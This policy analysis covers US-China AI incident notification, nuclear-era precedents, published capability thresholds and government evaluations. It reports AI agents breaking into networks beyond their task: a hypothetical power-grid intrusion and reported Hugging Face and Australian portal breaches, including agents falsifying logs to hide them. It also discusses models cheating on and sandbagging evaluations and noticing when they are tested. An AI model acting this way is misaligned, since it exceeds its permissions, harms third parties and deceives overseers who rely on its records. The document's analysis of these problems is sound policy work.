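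In a speech in New York that month, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ifeng reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he planned to discuss superintelligence with Chinese officials during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. Trump said the next day that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but he didn't say what the guardrails would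 be.

It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a session for the 27th. As of 5 December, there is no known public report that it took place, and neither government is known to have published a result. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the only exchange, or the officials may have met privately or postponed their meeting. In any case, there is still no public list of incidents that either country must report.

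### How an incident channel would work

Days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then agree on a threshold for alerting each other and assign technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

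Suppose a company in California is testing how well an AI agent can find software flaws. At two in the morning, the agent leaves the test network and uses a stolen password to enter the computers of a power company in Sichuan. The notification could then go as follows:

1. An automatic monitor notices the unexpected traffic. An engineer stops the agent at three o'clock and saves its logs.
2. By noon, the company has reported the break-in to a government office in Washington, as American law would have to require.
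3. Officials compare the report with the agreed threshold. The agent entered critical infrastructure in the other country without permission, so they decide to notify China.
4. They tell the Chinese technical office when the agent got in, which addresses and password it used, what it did and when it stopped. Chinese engineers check these details against the power company's own records and close the security hole.
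5. Each technical office informs its own minister. If the agent had cut off electricity to a city, the presidents would also speak.

The first two steps may be the hardest to get right. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Washington can't warn another government about an incident if nobody has told Washington. Logs can also be false. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying records. A notice based on such records could mislead both governments.

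#### How a notice could prevent a false alarm

Without a notice, China might discover the intrusion and assume that American military hackers were preparing to cut off the power in a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its analysts think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect the United States to report a real accident 90% of the time, and to send a false notice after a deliberate attack 30% of the time. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate then falls to 12.5% if a notice arrives and rises to 75% if none does. The rise is a real drawback of having a channel, because once China expects to hear about accidents, it will treat silence as evidence of an attack. A company that hid an embarrassing break-in from Washington would prevent it from sending a notice, and could make the United States look like an attacker.

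The notice is useful only because attackers send it less often than honest governments do. If it contained only an apology, any attacker could send the same one. A notice that reveals the password and the route into the network is more convincing, because a real attacker would lose its access by sending it.

#### What a notice cannot do

An incident channel would do little to address deliberate development. If an American lab decides to hand its research to AI and the work goes as planned, there is no incident to report. Beijing may consider that decision far more threatening than a break-in at a power company, but a message confirming it would only make Beijing more certain that the lab had made it.

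The channel could help when a lab passes a limit by accident. Sisson's examples of reportable incidents include unexpected behaviour during AI research, which might cover a model that turned out not to need the supervision its developers had planned. The lab could report the result and pause. But reporting would mean telling a rival about one of its most valuable discoveries, so both the lab and its government would be tempted to call the result an ordinary success.

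Regular talks are better suited to undisclosed and shifting red lines. Chinese officials could say at one meeting that a certain kind of research worried them, and at the next that a crisis over Taiwan had made them less patient. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, as with other signals of restraint or resolve.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The closest precedent is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. They would send urgent messages over the hotline that had linked Washington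 and Moscow since 1963.

Three other provisions would be useful for AI. The two governments had to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, again if war might result. They had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory towards the other. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, either could ask the other for information.

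For AI, the most valuable part of direct talks may be the right to ask about a suspicious incident. If a large American training run failed for no obvious reason, the United States could ask China about it before accusing anyone of sabotage. China would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, but asking would at least give both governments a day to investigate before anyone retaliated. Advance notice could also help if a company planned a large hacking exercise that might look like an attack from abroad.

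The comparison has limits. In 1971 the two governments owned all the weapons the agreement covered and knew where they were, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and may not know what their own agents have done. A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, while engineers can spend weeks working out whether an AI, a criminal or a foreign government was behind a break-in.

The agreement didn't make the superpowers open about their mistakes either. On 9 November 1979, a training program fed into American warning computers made it look as if a huge Soviet missile attack had begun. Operators recognised the error within minutes. Five days later, after newspapers had reported it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the mistake did not become public until the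 1990s. Each government could tell itself that its error had created no real risk of war, because officers had caught it in time.

That escape clause raises the same problem as unclear red lines, because a notification agreement also needs a threshold, and the country that has to report decides whether an incident passes it. If the threshold is too high, embarrassing incidents stay secret, and if it is too low, an important message may get lost among hundreds of trivial ones. The channel could use several levels, with daily technical reports for small incidents and immediate calls for large ones, but companies and governments would then have a reason to classify each incident one level too low.

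The superpowers built on the agreement. From 1972 they had a standing commission to discuss how it was working, and in 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres in both capitals to exchange notices. A regular US-China dialogue could serve the same purpose if the two countries keep holding it.

Even a timely notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket. It had informed Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

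### When nobody answers

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States for several days. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had used force and so had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

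China refused the call to show its anger, although the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. American officials expect to use a hotline when relations are at their worst, but Chinese leaders have often treated contact as a favour to withdraw when the other side behaves badly. By the time Washington tried to call about an AI incident, the incident would probably be public and might already have caused damage.

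The balloon incident also shows why timing matters. The Pentagon had already announced that it was tracking the balloon when China said it was a weather balloon blown off course, and few Americans believed the explanation. American officials later considered it possible that the wind had carried the balloon off its planned route, though they still thought its purpose was spying. If China had warned Washington before the balloon reached Alaska, the claim that it was there by accident would have been easier to believe.

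Routine contact might make a refusal to answer less likely. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew someone was at the other end. An AI channel could likewise require technical staff to acknowledge every notice, without waiting for a politician to approve a conversation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. But leaders could still order the staff to stop replying, and regular contact has barely begun.

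### Distrust on each side

Many people in Beijing suspect that American warnings about AI are a way to hold China back. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. China's foreign ministry has complained of "threat narratives", and Global Times attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to contain China's AI development, as Mint reported in *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. American policy gives them some reason for this suspicion. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

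The two governments may also fear different things. Shortly before the Washington summit, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI that centred on the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen named American models as new cyber threats and warned of fake videos that could destabilise the country. The law professor Henry Gao, quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), took the article to mean that China would never trade political security for an international safety deal. On a shared scale of risk, Beijing might therefore rank a convincing fake speech by Xi as a national emergency, while Washington would probably consider it a matter for social media companies.

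However, their concerns may be converging. On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports. That is close to the worry China's delegates had dismissed in Geneva. *Qiushi* didn't call for slower development, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

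American distrust concerns both China's conduct and the balance of power. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States needed to keep its lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Before the Washington summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's report on a Council on Foreign Relations panel.

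A detailed incident report on how an agent broke into a network would also show a rival what the agent can do, and perhaps how to build a similar one. Triolo therefore expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive details. The governments could limit each notice to what the victim needs to repair the damage, though a shorter notice is easier to fake.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, recommends starting with a regular exchange of research and plans, kept separate from any bargaining over export controls. Red lines might come later, once the two countries had restored a minimum of trust. This order suits the present relationship, because neither government would be likely to accept a limit the other proposed. It also assumes the two countries have time. The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 came eight years after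 the first hotline, and AI companies could automate much of their research in far less time.

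## How published capability thresholds compare

The United States and China have no agreed wording for the AI developments that worry them, but companies, laboratories and legislatures have published many capability thresholds. If one of these thresholds were clear enough for an outsider to apply, a foreign government could adopt it as a red line and avoid a long argument about definitions.

### Four voluntary frameworks

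Anthropic began the practice of publishing capability thresholds in September 2023, when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it stopped committing to pause unilaterally, and it now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version in less than five months.

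OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. The latest published version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing some of the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement appears to have been published by 5 December.

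Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The main Chinese example is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. Both are limits on a developer's own models, not threats against another country. To judge where a model falls relative to these lines, the developer considers what it can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and where people will use it.

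The table shortens the main triggers. Anthropic's come from the February 2026 version of its document and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version. Both companies have revised their documents since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many well-defended critical systems | Helps enough with major attacks to add severe expected harm | A yellow and a red line |
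| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; a higher threshold covers new and worse ones | High: gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes one unaided | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A yellow and a red line |
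| Automated AI research | Fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams | High: is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman researcher, or cuts the time between model generations to a fifth | Makes AI progress substantially faster, or fully automates a research team at similar cost | Covers uncontrolled, autonomous AI research |
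| Number or judgement? | Judgement | Judgement, with one number | Judgement | Test scores inform a judgement |
| Who decides? | Company executives, with board oversight | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies | The developer using the framework |
| What must follow? | Published risk reports and some safeguards; Anthropic recommends stricter ones for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspending development, release or both |
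| Can the author change it alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biological thresholds are the most alike, since all three companies worry about a model that makes up for an attacker's lack of skill or money. Even these are hard for outsiders to apply. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a tester has to estimate how far a novice would have got with those tools.

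The cyber thresholds have less in common. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no separate threshold for hacking, the skill that made Mythos alarming to both governments that spring. A foreign government that treated the policy as a full list of dangerous abilities would have missed hacking, which soon became its main concern.

Each developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of the company's risk reports, but the reviewers don't set the thresholds.

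The duties can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change. The safeguards required for the same capability could therefore loosen from one year to the next.

### How the definitions of automated AI research differ

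Automated AI research matters most here because Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to prompt sabotage. The companies define it by the workers an AI could replace, by how fast progress becomes, or by a mixture of the two.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two possible signs of it. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3, takes about four weeks.

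Google DeepMind's September 2025 text had separate levels for AI speeding up AI progress and AI replacing researchers. The first level applied when AI had made progress "substantially" faster than in the past. An earlier version gave doubling as an example, but the company removed the number. The second level applied when a system could do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and a company might be able to replace one team years before it could replace them all. Version 3.1 merged this area with the one on misalignment, which concerns AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

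Until February 2026, Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research was a year in which AI made as much progress as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this measure with the ability to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier teams in fields, such as AI, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power. Of the three companies' definitions, only this one explicitly concerns relations between states, but it doesn't specify how large a speed-up counts as dramatic.

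#### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a lab has an AI system that can do all the work of the 30 people who design and train its next models, equally well and at about the same cost. The lab improves its models only 1.6 times as fast as before, because it still has to wait for computer time to run experiments. At first, managers approve every large training run. Later they change the system's permissions so it can start the runs and train its successors by itself.

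| Definition | While managers approve each run | After they stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Probably not crossed: the speed-up is far below five and the system isn't superhuman | The same |
| Google DeepMind, speed | Depends on whether 1.6 times is "substantial" | The same |
| Google DeepMind, replacement | Crossed if "any team" means one team | The same |
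| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Not crossed: the speed-up is below two | The same |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably crossed, if 30 people are a "large" team | The same |
| Shanghai and Concordia | Probably yellow | Probably red |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' intelligence recursion | Not crossed | Crossed |

The change in permissions affects only the last two rows. The American companies' definitions describe what a system can do or how quickly research advances, so whether a threshold is met doesn't depend on whether the lab supervises its use of the ability. A rival may care much more about whether people are still in charge. In this example, the lab could cross its rival's red line without building a new model or passing another of its own thresholds.

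Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to tracking how much human work remains. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90% of it. A rival could watch the 26% figure rise, but Anthropic decides what counts as leading a task, and even at 100% the figure would not show whether a person could still stop the work.

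The definitions also use different starting points. A lab could double its pace by buying more chips, hiring more people or using AI, but only the last is automation. In November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That figure may not measure the same thing as Anthropic's old threshold, although the two sound close.

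### Legal thresholds

Legislators have mostly chosen something easier to count, training compute, which they measure in arithmetic operations.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | In force; the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 |
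| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

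The companies can't change these figures on their own. A developer can argue that a model above the European limit is harmless, and the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it.

None of the three laws prohibits companies from training models beyond the threshold. New York came closest to a prohibition. Its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

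Once a model passes the legal figure, the rules again rely largely on the developer's own judgement. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk and explain which ones they will accept. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but doesn't set those thresholds. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

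SB 53 puts numbers on the harm it covers, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Those numbers are more useful to a court after a disaster than to an engineer trying to determine whether a model could cause one.

The companies have started to combine the two systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses "systemic" risk to mean both the European and the Californian kinds. It covers OpenAI's released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. For a foreign reader, the framework is still one company's account of how it complies with two laws.

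#### What a compute figure captures

Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European figure and well below the other two.

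A figure for training compute is appealing because a company can work it out before training starts. A foreign government can only estimate it roughly, because satellites can't show how a data centre's owner divides the chips between training and serving customers.

Better training methods could quickly make a computing limit outdated. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and with less than the European threshold in three. Limits on training computation also leave out gains that come after training, such as from giving a model more time to think or running thousands of copies.

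Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If that count includes all the training that California counts, those models fall below the state's threshold for a "frontier" model. A government that used the same threshold as its red line would miss them too.

### The search for a shared limit

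In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He urged developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen.

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. The product is one sixteenth, the same as if it had given each a probability of one quarter. Its perplexity is therefore 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or the loss, which is about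 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. A lower loss is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on the company's own code. The last two columns show the converted figures, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
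| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

He did not say exactly where the first limit should be, but he suggested what might allow developers to go past it, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers).

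In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and each new threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model. They accepted that applying the standards would take some judgement.

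#### The case for perplexity

Ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, while perplexity has remained useful from GPT-2 to the present. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit on perplexity might catch a danger that no specific test covers.

Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a compute figure leaves out. If a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, its compute figure falls but its perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for that reason.

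#### The case against it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for doing tasks well, and its abilities can grow a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a general capability index, where higher is better, as ITHome reported:

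| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, in Anthropic's figures, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but the index rose from 130 to 140.

A second drawback is that developers could game the measure, for example by keeping pretraining just short of the limit and putting their remaining effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan's third objection is his fear that this would also make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for a high score. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have recently done better than its smaller ones on an automated test of misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67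 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Pachocki had acknowledged several problems himself, including that labs use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Not knowing the lowest possible loss could make a limit misleading, because equal drops in loss could differ greatly in importance. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have closed about a fifth of the gap, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it.

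Perplexity has another weakness as a red line between states. OpenAI measures it on private code, so nobody in China can repeat the test. If OpenAI published the code, other developers could train on it and score well without building a better general model. A trusted outside body could test every lab's models on new, secret text, but Chinese and American developers would have to give it access to their models, which are among their most valuable property.

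Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside companies. This would provide more information than loss alone, but it would be harder to state as a red line because two governments could disagree about how to weigh a worrying result on one measure against a reassuring result on another.

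#### A wait between models

Kaplan also supports a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this in November as part of a plan for American legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause in AI development but wants "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.

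Anthropic is trying a shorter version by itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make the next one more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged that use safe.

Suppose a lab could build a new model every 40 days if each model immediately helped to build its successor. It would produce about nine generations a year. A 14-day delay before each model could help would reduce that to just under seven, and a 90-day delay to just under three, if work on the next model stopped completely during the delay. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

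A waiting period has an advantage over a perplexity threshold because it doesn't require an exact measure of intelligence. Someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it and which research counts as safety work. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

The extra weeks could give a worried rival time to ask questions before the next advance, if it knew the wait had begun. But an outsider can't tell from power lines or chip purchases which model a lab's researchers are using. The rival would need to send inspectors or trust the company's word.

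Under Amodei's plan, authorities could also block the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. Today's company frameworks leave that decision mainly to the developer. The plan would give Washington the legal means, if it chose to use them, to stop a company from crossing another country's red line.

### Why safeguards may not satisfy a rival

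Company thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards, not when a rival state would act. China can't learn from OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks whether the American government would use the model, and the United States can't learn from it at what point China would retaliate. Neither government can learn this from the legal thresholds either, because those create duties to test, report and publish.

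The thresholds can still help a foreign government. They give officials a shared vocabulary for talks, and the reports that follow when a model crosses a threshold may reveal progress that spies would have missed.

Precautions that satisfy a company's threshold can make a model more likely to cross a rival government's red line. Suppose an American lab builds a model that can break into almost any network. It secures the weights, limits access to a few trusted employees and meets every condition in its framework. The lab may then consider the risk acceptable. The same precautions could make the model more alarming to Beijing, because China could no longer hope to copy it and the United States would have sole control of a working weapon.

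## Whether evaluations can show that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold is of little use unless somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Developers and governments try to do this with capability evaluations, which give a model tasks and use the results to judge what it could do in the world. These tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. A foreign government usually sees only some of the results.

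### How a capability evaluation works

Evaluators begin by choosing tasks as proxies for the dangerous activity, such as attacking a simulated company network instead of a real one. They then decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, how much computing power it may use, and whether to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Once they have scored the results, somebody has to judge whether the score amounts to, say, "significant" help for an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, which no test measures directly.

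A poor choice at any step can hide a model's ability. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated industrial plant called Cooling Tower. The model failed, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. A newer version completed the test in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

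The number of attempts matters too. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed another of the institute's simulated attacks once in ten tries. If the evaluators had stopped after five, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success. Even ten straight failures wouldn't have shown that the model was incapable of the attack, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time still fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Limits on computing can also hide a model's ability. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit the institute had set, so its score was a minimum.

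Models can also distort their own results. By July 2026, UK AISI had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, makes it look less capable. In one exercise, one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried ten ways of detecting them. Methods that used only the models' answers failed. Extra training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which then looked as if they had been sandbagging.

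#### When a company can't rule a threshold out

In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed its threshold, because it could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI also applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT Agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

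It is sensible for a company to add safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, because an unnecessary safeguard does fairly little harm. The same standard would be terrible for a rival government deciding whether to sabotage a lab. Hardly any leading lab could prove that its latest model was harmless, so the standard would justify sabotaging nearly all of them.

It has become even harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold for AI research. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that they no longer gave useful evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already could. Anthropic then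 questioned the last five, found that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful, and reported a result of 0 out of 16. That result may be right, but Anthropic does not appear to have questioned the other eleven in the same way.

### The government evaluators

Several governments now do their own testing. The table compares them as of December 2026.

| Evaluator | Access | What it tests | What it publishes | Does it declare thresholds crossed? |
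|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, often before release and with safeguards off | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | Many results and methods | It has no public threshold of its own, but comments on companies' ratings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed | Voluntary for American models; it can download many Chinese ones | Hacking, biology, software, science, mathematics | Reports on Chinese models until July 2026, then apparently nothing new | No; the National Security Agency (NSA) applies a classified hacking threshold |
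| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and access | Compliance with the AI Act, including severe risks | No capability results of its own that are publicly known | The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk, usually because of its training compute |
| Chinese regulators and state-backed laboratories | Regulators: compulsory assessment before public release. Laboratories: downloadable models and paid access | Regulators: mostly forbidden content. Laboratories: also hacking, biology and loss of control | Standards and research papers | Regulators: no. Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones |

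CAISI's position is the most unsettled. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In July it still published an assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing and had no permanent head, and that its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

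The executive order created a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners get them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The United States now also has an official capability threshold, but rival governments can't read it.

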